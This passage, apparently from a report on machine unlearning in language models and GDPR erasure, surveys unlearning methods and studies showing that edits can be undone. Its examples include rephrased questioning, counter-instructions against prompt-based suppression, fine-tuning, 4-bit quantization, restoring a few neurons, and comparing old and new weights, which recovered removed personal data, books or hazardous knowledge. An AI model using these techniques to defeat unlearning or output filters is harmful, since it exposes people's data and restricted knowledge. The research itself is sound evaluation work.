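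Hutson and colleagues advise developers to use filters for everyday safety and exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, which leaves a record they can defend in an audit. Exact and certified unlearning are expensive or, for many models, unavailable. Changing the weights with a little extra training costs less.

### Edits to the weights

Ordinary training reduces the loss on a text by moving the weights against the gradient. The most direct weight edit changes the sign and applies the formula to the forget set:

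new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on the forget set

Gradient ascent starts from the finished weights and makes the model worse at predicting the text to be removed. *UNO* (2025) describes it as a simple way of reversing the training updates, but it does not retrace them.

The procedure also has no natural stopping point. It raises the loss on a passage, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that passage. If the model gives the phone number a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. At 0.001 the loss is 6.9, and at one in a million it is 13.8. Every tenfold cut in the probability adds another 2.3, so shrinking a negligible probability raises the loss as much as the first, useful cut did. If the procedure runs for too long, its updates ruin the whole model.

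*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a loss, known as NPO, that levels off. It is an adaptation of preference training, in which developers show a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. NPO uses only the worse one. Take a prompt from the forget set and the answer that the model should stop giving. Let r be the probability of that answer under the edited model, divided by its probability under the original model. The developer then minimises

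L_forget = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1. As r approaches zero the loss does too, and there is little left to gain. Each update equals the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and about 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. If β is close to zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO is almost the same as gradient ascent. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO does not specify what the model should answer instead. Other methods do, for example by training the model to reply that it does not know.

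L_forget measures only the unwanted answers. The weights that produce this phone number also help to produce other numbers and sentences, and an update can damage those without affecting L_forget. Developers therefore often add a second term:

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

L_retain is the ordinary training loss on a sample of text that the model should still handle well, and λ sets the weight of this loss. If an update harms performance on the sample, L_retain rises and later updates work to reduce it. L_retain protects only what the sample represents, and the knowledge most at risk is usually closely related to the target. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, used gradient ascent and NPO to remove individual Wikipedia articles from a model. Both methods degraded facts from related articles about as fast as facts found only in the target article.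 *Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that this limitation is fundamental, because ordinary training entangles memorised text with general knowledge.

Other edits steer the model's internal representations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Shilov and colleagues use as a point of comparison, works on one of these layers. The developer picks a random direction and trains the model until text about the unwanted topic produces activations that point that way, so later layers receive something close to noise. Here too, a second term in the training objective protects other abilities by penalising changes to the activations that ordinary text produces.

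Researchers disagree about how to classify such edits. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, counts gradient ascent among the methods intended to remove knowledge, but Yoon and colleagues call it suppression. Suppression seems the better description, because gradient ascent trains the model to make the text unlikely, and a retrained model might not give it an especially low probability. In case A, a model retrained without the relevant pages would give the correct seven digits about the same one-in-ten-million chance as any others. If an edit pushed that chance far lower, the correct number would be the least likely of all, and someone who can read the probabilities might identify it that way. A model edited with RMU may produce nonsense when asked about the missing topic, whereas a retrained model would probably answer fluently, though often wrongly.

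### Retraining one part of the system

Exact unlearning avoids these doubts because it does retrain, but only a part of the system. The best-known method is SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training and comes from *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer has to adopt it before training begins:

1. Divide the dataset at random into parts called shards, with each item in only one shard.
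2. Train a separate model on each shard, and do not share any updates between the models.
3. To answer a query, run all the models and combine their answers, for instance by majority vote.
4. To delete an item, take it out of its shard and retrain that shard's model.

The other models never used the item, so full retraining could have produced the same system. The developer can reduce the work further by feeding each shard to its model in slices and saving the weights before adding each new slice. Retraining can then resume from the last version saved before the item was added, which reduces the work for a single deletion by at most a third on average. The developer must also destroy the versions saved after that point, because the item has influenced them.

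With 20 shards of equal size, one deletion requires retraining one model out of 20, or 5 per cent of the system. The advantage shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. A random deletion misses any given shard with probability 19/20, so K deletions all miss it with probability (19/20)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

20 × (1 − (19/20)^K)

For 30 deletions, this comes to 20 × (1 − 0.215), or about 15.7 shards.

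| Random deletions handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 30 | 15.7 | 79% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

The experiments in *Machine Unlearning* match this calculation, showing no time savings beyond about three deletions per shard. Handling 30 deletions one at a time would take even longer in total, as long as one and a half full retrainings, although each person would wait less for their own deletion.

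The amount of retraining depends on how many documents must be removed, not how many people ask. If the phone number in case A appears on 40 web pages, a single request affects about 17.4 of the 20 shards on average. The song in case B, with copies all over the web, would probably be in every shard, so the developer would have to retrain the whole system. A developer can reduce the amount of retraining by grouping items that are likely to be deleted together. The company in case C, for instance, could have put all of each user's photographs in one shard. But if it deceived all its users, every shard would still be affected.

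SISA also makes a system less accurate, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. On simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a single model had the right category among its top five guesses 92.9 per cent of the time. SISA did about 16 points worse, though a better way of combining the models' answers narrowed the gap to about 12 points. Bogen and colleagues add that methods of this kind are very expensive for generative models, and that nobody can apply them to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

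### What a mathematical bound would tell a judge

Some approximate methods come with a proof of how close their results are to those of retraining. The usual standard is (ε, δ)-unlearning, under which the probability of any outcome after unlearning is at most e^ε times its probability after retraining, plus δ, and vice versa. An outcome can be any property of the resulting model, such as reciting a deleted phone number when asked.

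Suppose one retraining run in 1,000 would by chance produce a model that recites the number. If δ is zero, the bound has the following consequences.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Unlearned models that recite the number, at most | Highest confidence a test could justify that the model is unlearned, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7 in 1,000 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 148 in 1,000 | 99.3% |

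The last column assumes a judge who initially thinks it equally likely that the developer retrained the model or used the unlearning method. An expert may run any test on the model. If ε is 0.1, no result could justify more than 52.5 per cent confidence that the developer used unlearning, so for most purposes the methods are interchangeable. If ε is 5, a result could justify 99.3 per cent confidence and the developer's certificate would still be correct. The method may perform much better than its bound, but the certificate is not evidence of that. If about one retraining run in 148 would produce a model that recites the number, a bound of ε = 5 allows more than 99 per cent of unlearned models to recite it.

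A judge should also look at δ. A developer who fully retrains the model for 99 out of 100 requests and ignores the other, chosen at random, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. A tolerable δ therefore has to be very small, especially if the developer receives many requests.

Alkhatib and colleagues object that closeness to a retrained model guarantees nothing about outputs, because a tiny change in the weights can have a large effect. For example, if a model computes a × b × x and a × x is a million, changing b by 0.001 changes the output by 1,000. This is a good objection to methods that only keep the edited weights numerically close to the retrained ones, but not to (ε, δ)-unlearning, which covers every set of outcomes, including those defined by what the model outputs. However, that guarantee is only relative to retraining, so if retrained models usually recite the number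 because they learned it from other pages, an unlearned model may do so too.

Proofs of removal exist mainly for models with a convex loss, such as linear and logistic regression. A strictly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and training ends at its single lowest point. Deleting one record moves that point slightly. A developer can calculate a step towards the new lowest point, prove a limit on the remaining error and add enough random noise to the weights to hide that error. Chatbots and face recognition use neural networks, whose loss has many valleys. Where training ends then depends on the path training took.

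A partial solution for neural networks is to train most of the network on public data and fit only a final linear layer to the personal data. The proof then covers that layer. A face-recognition company could do this, but the proof would be of little use if the company had also trained the rest of the network on its users' photographs. Researchers have also developed certified methods for whole neural networks. Alkhatib and colleagues tested one on an image model, but ran it for as many passes through the retained data as retraining used, so the test did not show that the method needs less computation. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all approximate methods with proofs were designed for models that classify or predict, and they do not readily transfer to generative models. A chatbot developer that offers a court a value of ε should therefore have to show that the assumptions behind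 the proof hold for its model.

### Models with removable parts

Developers who expect to have to delete data can also design a model so that certain data mainly affects certain weights, which they can remove later. Researchers proposed several such designs in 2025 and 2026.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that keeps entire datasets separate. It is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several sub-networks, called experts. The researchers first trained a model on public data. They then trained one new expert on each of seven further datasets, with the public model's weights frozen. Removing the news expert from the complete 37-billion-weight model made it worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks. Because no other expert trained on the news dataset, removing this one also removes the dataset's influence, except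 for any trace from an optional step that tunes the router on similar public texts. This would suit a publisher whose licence to a developer has expired. To remove a single article, the developer would have to retrain the expert.

Shilov and colleagues train all the weights together but control which data can change which weights. They reserve some weights for a topic, and documents labelled as being on that topic change only those weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They tested the method on biology in a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, and it slowed the learning of other knowledge by about 6 per cent. The method tolerates some labelling mistakes because, once the reserved weights have specialised in biology, unlabelled biology texts also tend to change them more than they change the other weights.

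Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured this advantage on a model of 800 million weights, with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. They expressed a model's remaining performance on a removed topic as the share of ordinary training needed to match it. When half the training data had no labels, this share was 60 per cent after removing the modules and 85 per cent for a model trained without the labelled documents. It cannot fall to zero, because general knowledge of language helps to predict any text. The result matters legally because retraining removes only the documents that a developer has found. But removal was not exact even with complete labels, because the researchers let about half of the updates from each topic change the shared weights too. They tested models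 of up to 5 billion weights, far smaller than the leading chatbots.

Ghosal and colleagues isolate much smaller pieces of data. They trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 neurons (small computing units) that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool are active when the model trains on it. The model tends to store facts that appear in many articles in the shared neurons, and facts that appear in only one article in the 100 assigned to that article. When the researchers switched off an article's 100 neurons and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost most of the facts found only in the first article but kept those that also appeared in others. The results closely matched those of retraining.

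Switching neurons off, however, leaves the information in the weights, and anyone who has the model and the article's title can switch the neurons on again, so the method is more like a filter than like retraining. The developer could permanently set the weights of those neurons to zero, but other articles use them too. Each article uses 100 of the pool's 8,000 neurons, so each neuron serves about 75,000 articles, and 55 permanent deletions would remove about half the pool. The design might therefore cope with a few permanent deletions, but not with a steady stream of erasure requests.

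Storing the information outside the weights would avoid this problem. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) proposes a model that keeps what it learns about individual training items in an external memory, so the developer can make it forget an item by deleting that item's entry. This is much closer to deleting a row from a database, but the memory grows with the dataset.

All these designs require a decision before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model and trains it further to move hazardous biological knowledge into experts that the developer can then remove. Much of the knowledge stayed in the other weights, which still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points on a test of hazardous biology after the researchers removed the experts. The researchers needed a separate clean-up step to remove this remaining knowledge.

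## What can still be recovered after a filter or an edit

### High forgetting scores and leaked answers

An edited model can pass the standard test of forgetting and still answer questions about what it was supposed to forget. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, found this by measuring the same edited models in two ways. It used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whom the model cannot have read about anywhere else. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about three billion weights, on the whole set and then tried to make it forget two, ten or twenty of the authors.

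They compared six methods. Two add material to the model's input without changing its weights. The other four change the weights: NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), AltPO (which also trains the model towards plausible alternative answers) and RMU.

The standard score is called forget quality. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator calculates a truth ratio, which compares the probability the model gives to several wrong answers with the probability it gives to a reworded correct one. The evaluator does the same for a reference model that never trained on the forgotten authors. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios by finding the largest gap between them:

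D = maximum over t of |F_edited(t) − F_reference(t)|

Here F(t) is the share of questions with a truth ratio of t or less. As *TULIP* (2026) explains, forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A score of 0.999 means that the test found no sign of a difference, not that 99.9 per cent of the information is gone.

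The test is also weak when the forget set is small. A forget set of two authors gives only 40 questions to compare per model. At that size, a score of 0.919 means the largest gap was 5 questions in 40, and 0.999 means it was 3. The gap would have to reach 13 questions before the score fell below 0.05, the usual threshold for a significant difference.

For the second measurement, the researchers had another language model write questions to draw out the forgotten facts and rewrite any that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. They used eight styles of questioning on each of the 40 questions, which gave 320 responses per method.

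| Method | Forget quality (two authors) | Responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The two measurements disagree partly because forget quality is calculated from the probabilities of fixed answers to questions in their original wording, not from what the model writes. A model can have the same spread of truth ratios as the reference model and still give the right answer when a question is asked in another way. Even the plainest of the eight questioning styles produced leaks in 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of responses. Multiple-choice questions produced the fewest, at 45 to 70 per cent. Translating the original questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95 per cent of responses, but leakage was measured differently in that test.

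The leak rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. Gupta and colleagues compare them with the rates before unlearning, but not with those of a model that never trained on the two authors, which would get some answers right by guessing. Their main example of a recovered fact is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name. The automatic scoring was also imperfect, and a person who checked ten responses agreed with it on seven. In one of the other three, the edited model had invented occupations for an author's parents, and the scoring model counted this as a leak.

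But some of the leaks can't be guesses. A model edited with NPO reproduced a 27-word sentence about the other author's parents exactly as it appeared in the training data. The study is therefore good evidence that facts remained in the edited models, but weaker evidence of how many.

*Decouple to Forget* (2026) put a different method through a milder test, spreading the clues in each of 80 TOFU questions over several turns of a conversation. The rate of forgetting barely changed, falling from 0.96 to 0.95. The edit therefore withstood a longer exchange, but the conversations did not adapt to the model's answers, so the test doesn't show whether it would withstand a persistent questioner.

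### Suppression outside the weights

Gupta and colleagues did not attack the two methods that work through the model's input, because these had already done badly on the standard score. *DUET* (2026) tested such a method on 500 questions about Harry Potter. The unprotected model scored 39.99, and an instruction placed before every question reduced this to 4.52. A single counter-instruction from the user raised it back to 37.62, removing almost all of the protection. When the researchers trained the model to behave the same way without the instruction, the suppression was harder to reverse.

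A user cannot get past an output filter through this kind of persuasion, but the filter can still miss things. When *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study that fine-tuned commercial models on novels, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's filter often returned an empty answer and named the book that the model had started to recite. The filter clearly reduced what came out, but the study still reports that verbatim matches of more than 50 words, collected over many attempts, covered 41.6 per cent of *Sapiens*, one of the books the filter had named. Unlike the study's headline figures, this one does not depend on short matches that could be coincidental.

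### Answers that remain inside the model

Researchers with access to the weights can look for knowledge that a model does not express. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined published models that had been made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The main figures are in a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

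In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Guessing would pick the correct answer on only a quarter of those questions.

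The knowledge appeared to be hidden in two ways. Some methods had in effect trained the model to scramble its processing of text about cybersecurity. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, let the model compute the answer in its middle layers and suppressed it shortly before the output. In some models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again. This change requires the original weights, and anyone who has those doesn't need to recover anything. But the result is evidence that the rest of the model still held the knowledge, because so small a change could hardly have restored the answers otherwise.

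The edits to these models were meant to remove knowledge of a whole subject, whereas the person in case A wants one phone number removed. A model can often work out the answer to a cybersecurity question from general knowledge of computing, but it cannot work out an arbitrary phone number. Even so, a developer might offer an edit like gradient ascent or NPO in case A, and these results give reason to doubt that a model holds less information in its weights just because it reveals less in its answers.

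### Further training

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and this often reverses an edit. In a 2024 experiment recounted by 新智元, researchers retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove. They then tested the models on others that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The two groups had to be separate because a correct answer about a fact used in retraining could come from the retraining itself, rather than from information that remained after unlearning.

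Newer methods have not solved this problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduced K-FADE and compared it with RMU and another earlier method on a model with seven billion weights. None of the three withstood fine-tuning. K-FADE held up best when the new training text was unrelated to the forgotten subject, but it too failed when the text was related. A company that fine-tunes an edited medical model on its own medical documents could therefore undo the edit without meaning to.

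Suppression by ordinary safety training can be just as easy to reverse. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, at several stages of training. The model reproduced up to 92 per cent of a test book before the training that turns such a model into a chatbot, and between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami then raised the figure to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. These figures include matches as short as five words, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size. In a separate comparison, the researchers fine-tuned commercial models on different texts and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels recovered about as much of the book as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories recovered very little. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* attributes the difference to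 the models' original training, which almost certainly included Woolf's work.

### Compression

An edit can also fail with no attacker involved. Companies often compress a model before they deploy it by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantization. With 4 bits per weight, only 16 values are available, and every weight moves to a nearby one. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why this can reverse unlearning. The distance between neighbouring values is

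Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N

where N is the number of bits. If an edit moves a weight by much less than Δ, the old and the new weight will usually round to the same value. Suppose the weights lie between −0.08 and 0.08, so that Δ is 0.01 at 4 bits. An edit of 0.001 then changes the rounded value of only about one weight in ten. At 8 bits Δ is 0.000625, and every edit of that size survives.

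Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, measured how compression affects models that had been made to unlearn BBC news articles. At full precision, these models kept on average about 13 per cent of the original model's knowledge of the articles. After compression to 4 bits, the figure was about 54 per cent.

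Their results also show that compression restores both the unwanted knowledge and the knowledge the edit wasn't supposed to damage. In one version of gradient ascent, compression reversed the edit as a whole, raising the score on questions about the removed articles from 27.1 to 50.9 and the score on articles the model was meant to remember from 23.1 to 45.8.

Several recent methods resist this. Wang and colleagues simulate the rounding during unlearning and change only the layers that matter most for forgetting. With their method, the compressed model in the same example scored 33.0 on the removed articles and 38.9 on the others. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its method, the model's score for knowledge of removed news articles rose from about 19 to 29 after 4-bit compression, while its score for removed books fell. *KUDA* (2026) reports no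 consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, although 4-bit compression made the model somewhat worse in general.

This seems the easiest of the weaknesses described here for a developer to manage. A developer that runs its own model knows how it will compress the weights and can test the compressed version before deployment. But if it publishes the weights, other people choose how to compress them.

### Distilling the edited model into a fresh one

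Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether a model that behaves like a retrained one has lost the knowledge.

Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean text and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the reference model until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its behaviour, the first model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the first learned it much faster, so its weights must have kept something useful. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model.

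In practice a developer has no retrained reference model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues next used an edited model as the teacher and a model with random weights as the student. The student resisted relearning much better than the edited model did, and in some experiments almost as well as a model retrained on filtered data. The student's resistance depended on the teacher. In one arithmetic experiment, a teacher edited with RMU had lost many of the skills it was meant to keep, and its student resisted relearning less than the students of better teachers did.

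Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a partly damaged copy of the edited model:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × edited weights + α × β × random noise

If α is zero, the student begins as an exact copy of the edited model. As α approaches one, the student keeps less of the old weights and must train longer to regain its abilities. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, and it took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing as retraining.

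That is a modest saving. If the same proportion held for a model like Grok 4, which cost an estimated $490 million to train, the procedure would cost roughly $290 million to $390 million. No developer would spend that much to remove one phone number. But many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and editing the large model first would add little to the cost.

The evidence comes from small models and broad targets. The language experiment used a model of 100 million weights, and half of its training data was Korean text. On Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion weights, the method made unlearning of hazardous knowledge more durable but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent on average. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to insufficient training, since they distilled on only a tiny fraction of the amount of text used in the original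 training. The student also learns by imitating the teacher on unsorted training text, which may still include the documents to be deleted. A developer with a duty to delete them would have to remove them from that text first, as it would for retraining.

### What two versions of a model reveal

Retraining without a document removes its influence from the new model, but can make the document easier to recover for someone who kept the old model. The two models differ mainly because only the old one trained on the removed data, so differences between their predictions are clues to what that data was.

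Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this on two small language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned each model on a dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point with a tenth of the data removed. This was exact unlearning for that dataset. They then supplied the first half of each removed passage and counted how often they could recover the second half word for word. The table gives the results for one of their datasets.

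| What the attacker has | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

Recovery from the new model alone was low, which confirms that retraining worked. Compared with using the old model alone, using both models more than doubled recovery for Phi-1.5 but added only about five percentage points for Llama 2 7B. This fits the study's finding that comparing the two models helps less when the old one has memorised the data more thoroughly, since most of it can then be recovered from the old model alone.

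In these experiments, the missing tenth of the data was the only deliberate difference between the versions. A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in many other ways, including the rest of its training data, which should make the comparison harder. A small update made only to comply with one request is more revealing. If a developer announces that it has removed a named person's data and then publishes new weights, anyone with a copy of the old weights knows whose data to look for.

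The attacker does not always need the old weights. Wu and colleagues point out that someone could have questioned the old model through an interface that shows probabilities, saved the results, and compared them with the new model's. A company can reduce this risk by hiding probabilities and by removing many people's data in one update that also contains other changes. These risks do not make retraining worse than keeping the old model in service, but they do mean that people whose data has been removed still have an interest in what happens to the old copies.

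### Damage to other abilities

A test of what a model has forgotten means little without a test of what it can still do, because a model that can no longer answer anything will not leak data. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, reports an example from a team at Hefei University of Technology that works on models that process both images and text. After an existing unlearning method was applied, a model asked where someone lived repeated one word over and over. It gave the same word when the team asked for the hair colour of a person in a photograph. This model would have scored very well on a test that counted only leaked facts.

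Wang and colleagues' results include a similar failure. Gradient ascent with no term to protect other knowledge scored zero on both the removed articles and the articles the model was supposed to remember. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) abbreviates some sample answers because the models repeated the same words so many times.

Better methods do much less harm. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the four weight edits left general usefulness between 0.48 and 0.53 on a scale that combines several measures, whether the model had to forget two, ten or twenty authors. In the conversations that *Decouple to Forget* tested, the model answered questions about other authors as correctly as before, but the overlap between its wording and the reference answers fell from 0.92 to 0.82. This kind of damage is easy to overlook, because a user who sees a slightly worse answer has no reason to connect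 it with someone else's erasure request.

### Many requests in sequence

A developer with millions of users must plan for more than one edit. Gupta and colleagues' larger forget sets provide some evidence on volume, but they don't show that the methods worked less well for twenty people than for two. The forget quality of the two methods that work through the input fell from 0.266 and 0.405 with two authors to 0.001 and 0.006 with twenty, which the researchers interpret as a decline in the methods. But the number of questions also rose from 40 to 400, and a statistical test detects smaller differences when it has more data. The same largest gap, 12.5 percentage points, gives a score of 0.92 with 40 questions and only about 0.004 with 400. The low scores do show that both methods differ detectably from the reference model.

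The researchers also removed each group of authors in one operation, whereas erasure requests arrive one after another. Each new edit then starts from weights that all the earlier edits have changed, and one risk is that damage could build up gradually. If every edit reduced some ability by 0.1 per cent of what remained, the model would have about 37 per cent of that ability left after 1,000 edits. The 0.1 per cent loss is only an illustration, and a developer could repair some of the damage with ordinary training.

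But further training can bring forgotten material back. A later edit is itself a form of training, so removing the thousandth person's data might partly restore the first person's. The developer would have to keep testing for everything it had removed, which would require some record of what that was. If it also released a new version after each request, observers could compare each version with the next, and the two would differ mainly in one person's data. Handling requests in batches reduces all these problems.

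### From small models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments used models with between 100 million and eight billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots. Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger models or other model families. TOFU is also artificial in that the model learned about its fictional authors from a short, recent round of training on one dataset, while a real person's details may be on many web pages used at different stages of training.

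Commercial models may leak less, because a company can combine an edit with filters, limit how often a user can ask questions and block accounts that keep probing for the same fact. But they may also leak more, because larger models generally memorise more and attackers have better tools. The model that wrote the questions in Gupta and colleagues' experiment had only eight billion weights, and attackers in late 2026 have access to much more capable ones.

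The most direct evidence on commercial models concerns safety training and filters, because companies rarely disclose whether or how they have used unlearning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* tested GPT-4o on 81 books and found that, before fine-tuning, it never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of them. After the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own interface, matches of more than 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of the children's novel *Coraline*. No other book had a higher figure, and most came out in much shorter fragments. The result still shows that a commercial model's weights can hold most of a book even when ordinary users see only short fragments of it.

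Experiments on small models show that several widely used kinds of edit can pass the usual tests and fail harder ones. The experiments can't show that a particular chatbot leaks a particular phone number, so a company that relies on such an edit needs evidence from its own model, tested under attacks at least as strong as those researchers have published.

### Hosted and released models

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has ways to limit recovery that disappear once it publishes them.

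| | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Runs on every answer | Anyone can leave it out |
| Further training | Only if the company offers it | Anyone can do it |
| Compression | The company chooses and can test it | Each user chooses |
| Repeated attempts | The company can detect and limit them | Nobody sees them |
| Old version | The company can withdraw it | Copies remain in circulation |

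Fine-tuning services let customers change a model whose weights they never see, but the company still controls those weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* points out that the company can store the weight changes K-FADE makes and easily add them again after a customer's fine-tuning. This keeps the suppression in place, though it may not remove the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap studied models edited with K-FADE or a similar method. When they reversed one general shift in the models' internal signals, the correct answer ranked first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent.

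Hosting a model also gives only limited protection against recovery. The company's employees can access the weights, and an intruder could steal them. Former users may have saved answers or probabilities from the old version.

Once a model's weights have been released, even a perfect edit doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. If Meta published a version of Llama 3.1 70B with *Harry Potter* completely removed, every copy of the original downloaded since 2024 would still contain the book. Anyone who wanted the text could use an old copy, and anyone with both versions could compare them.

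## Erasure requests and orders under the GDPR

The GDPR can oblige a developer to remove personal data from a trained model when a person requests erasure under Article 17, or when a supervisory authority orders it after finding that the developer trained the model unlawfully. An authority can consider the cost of a measure before ordering it, but Article 17 has no exception for requests that are expensive to carry out. In theory, a developer therefore has a stronger cost argument against an erasure order for unlawfully training on millions of people's data than against one person's justified request.

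### One person's request

Erasure is among the GDPR rights people use most often, according to *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure*, the law firm Matheson's summary of a joint enforcement exercise by 32 authorities. A person requesting erasure needs one of six grounds.

| Ground in Article 17(1) | Example from AI training |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its purpose | A developer keeps scraped pages after training and has no further use for them |
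| The person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis applies | A user who agreed to training on their chats has a change of mind |
| The person objects, and no legitimate grounds override the objection | A private person does not want a chatbot to give out their phone number |
| The controller processed the data unlawfully | A developer had no legal basis for scraping a members-only forum |
| EU or national law requires erasure | A statute limits how long a company may keep certain records |
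| An online service collected the data from a child | A games company trains a model on children's messages |

For data scraped from the web, the most useful ground for erasure is usually an objection. Private developers often rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a legitimate purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not override that purpose. Under Article 21, a person can object to such processing for reasons related to their own situation. The developer must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces nearly identical rules. In *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, its response to a 2024 consultation, the ICO accepts that the right to erasure does not apply if the developer's interest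 prevails, but expects developers to assess each request separately.

The outcome depends on how broadly one describes the developer's interest. The developer has almost no interest in keeping one private phone number, because the chatbot would work just as well without it. Its interest in keeping a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would outweigh almost any single objection. The narrow description fits Article 21 better, since the objection concerns only one person's data. But if retraining is the only way to remove the number, the developer will cite the cost of retraining as its reason for keeping it, and the cost of the whole model will again weigh against the objection.

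Under the exceptions in Article 17(3), a controller may keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health or for legal claims. It may also keep data for archiving, research or statistics if erasure would seriously impair that work. Freedom of information would often allow a developer to refuse a politician who wants a chatbot to stop mentioning a well-documented scandal, but it would rarely justify keeping a private person's phone number.

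None of these exceptions mentions cost or technical difficulty. By contrast, Article 14 requires a controller that obtained data from someone other than the person concerned to inform that person unless this would take disproportionate effort. Article 19 makes the same exception to the duty to tell recipients of the data about an erasure. The legislators evidently could have written such an exception into Article 17 but did not. Grasshoff and colleagues report the French CNIL's view that a controller may in principle refuse to retrain because of the very high cost. The wording of Article 17 gives this view little support. A better basis for it is proportionality, a general principle of EU law under which a burden should not exceed what its aim requires.

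The time limits also favour measures that are faster than retraining. The developer must erase the data "without undue delay" and tell the person what it has done within one month, or within three months if requests are complex or numerous. If it refuses, it must give reasons and explain that the person can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. Training Grok 4 took a little over 100 days by Epoch AI's estimate, so a developer that began retraining such a model on the day of the request would not finish before the three-month deadline. It could reply in time that it had installed a filter and would remove the data at the next training run, but the person could argue that this delay was undue.

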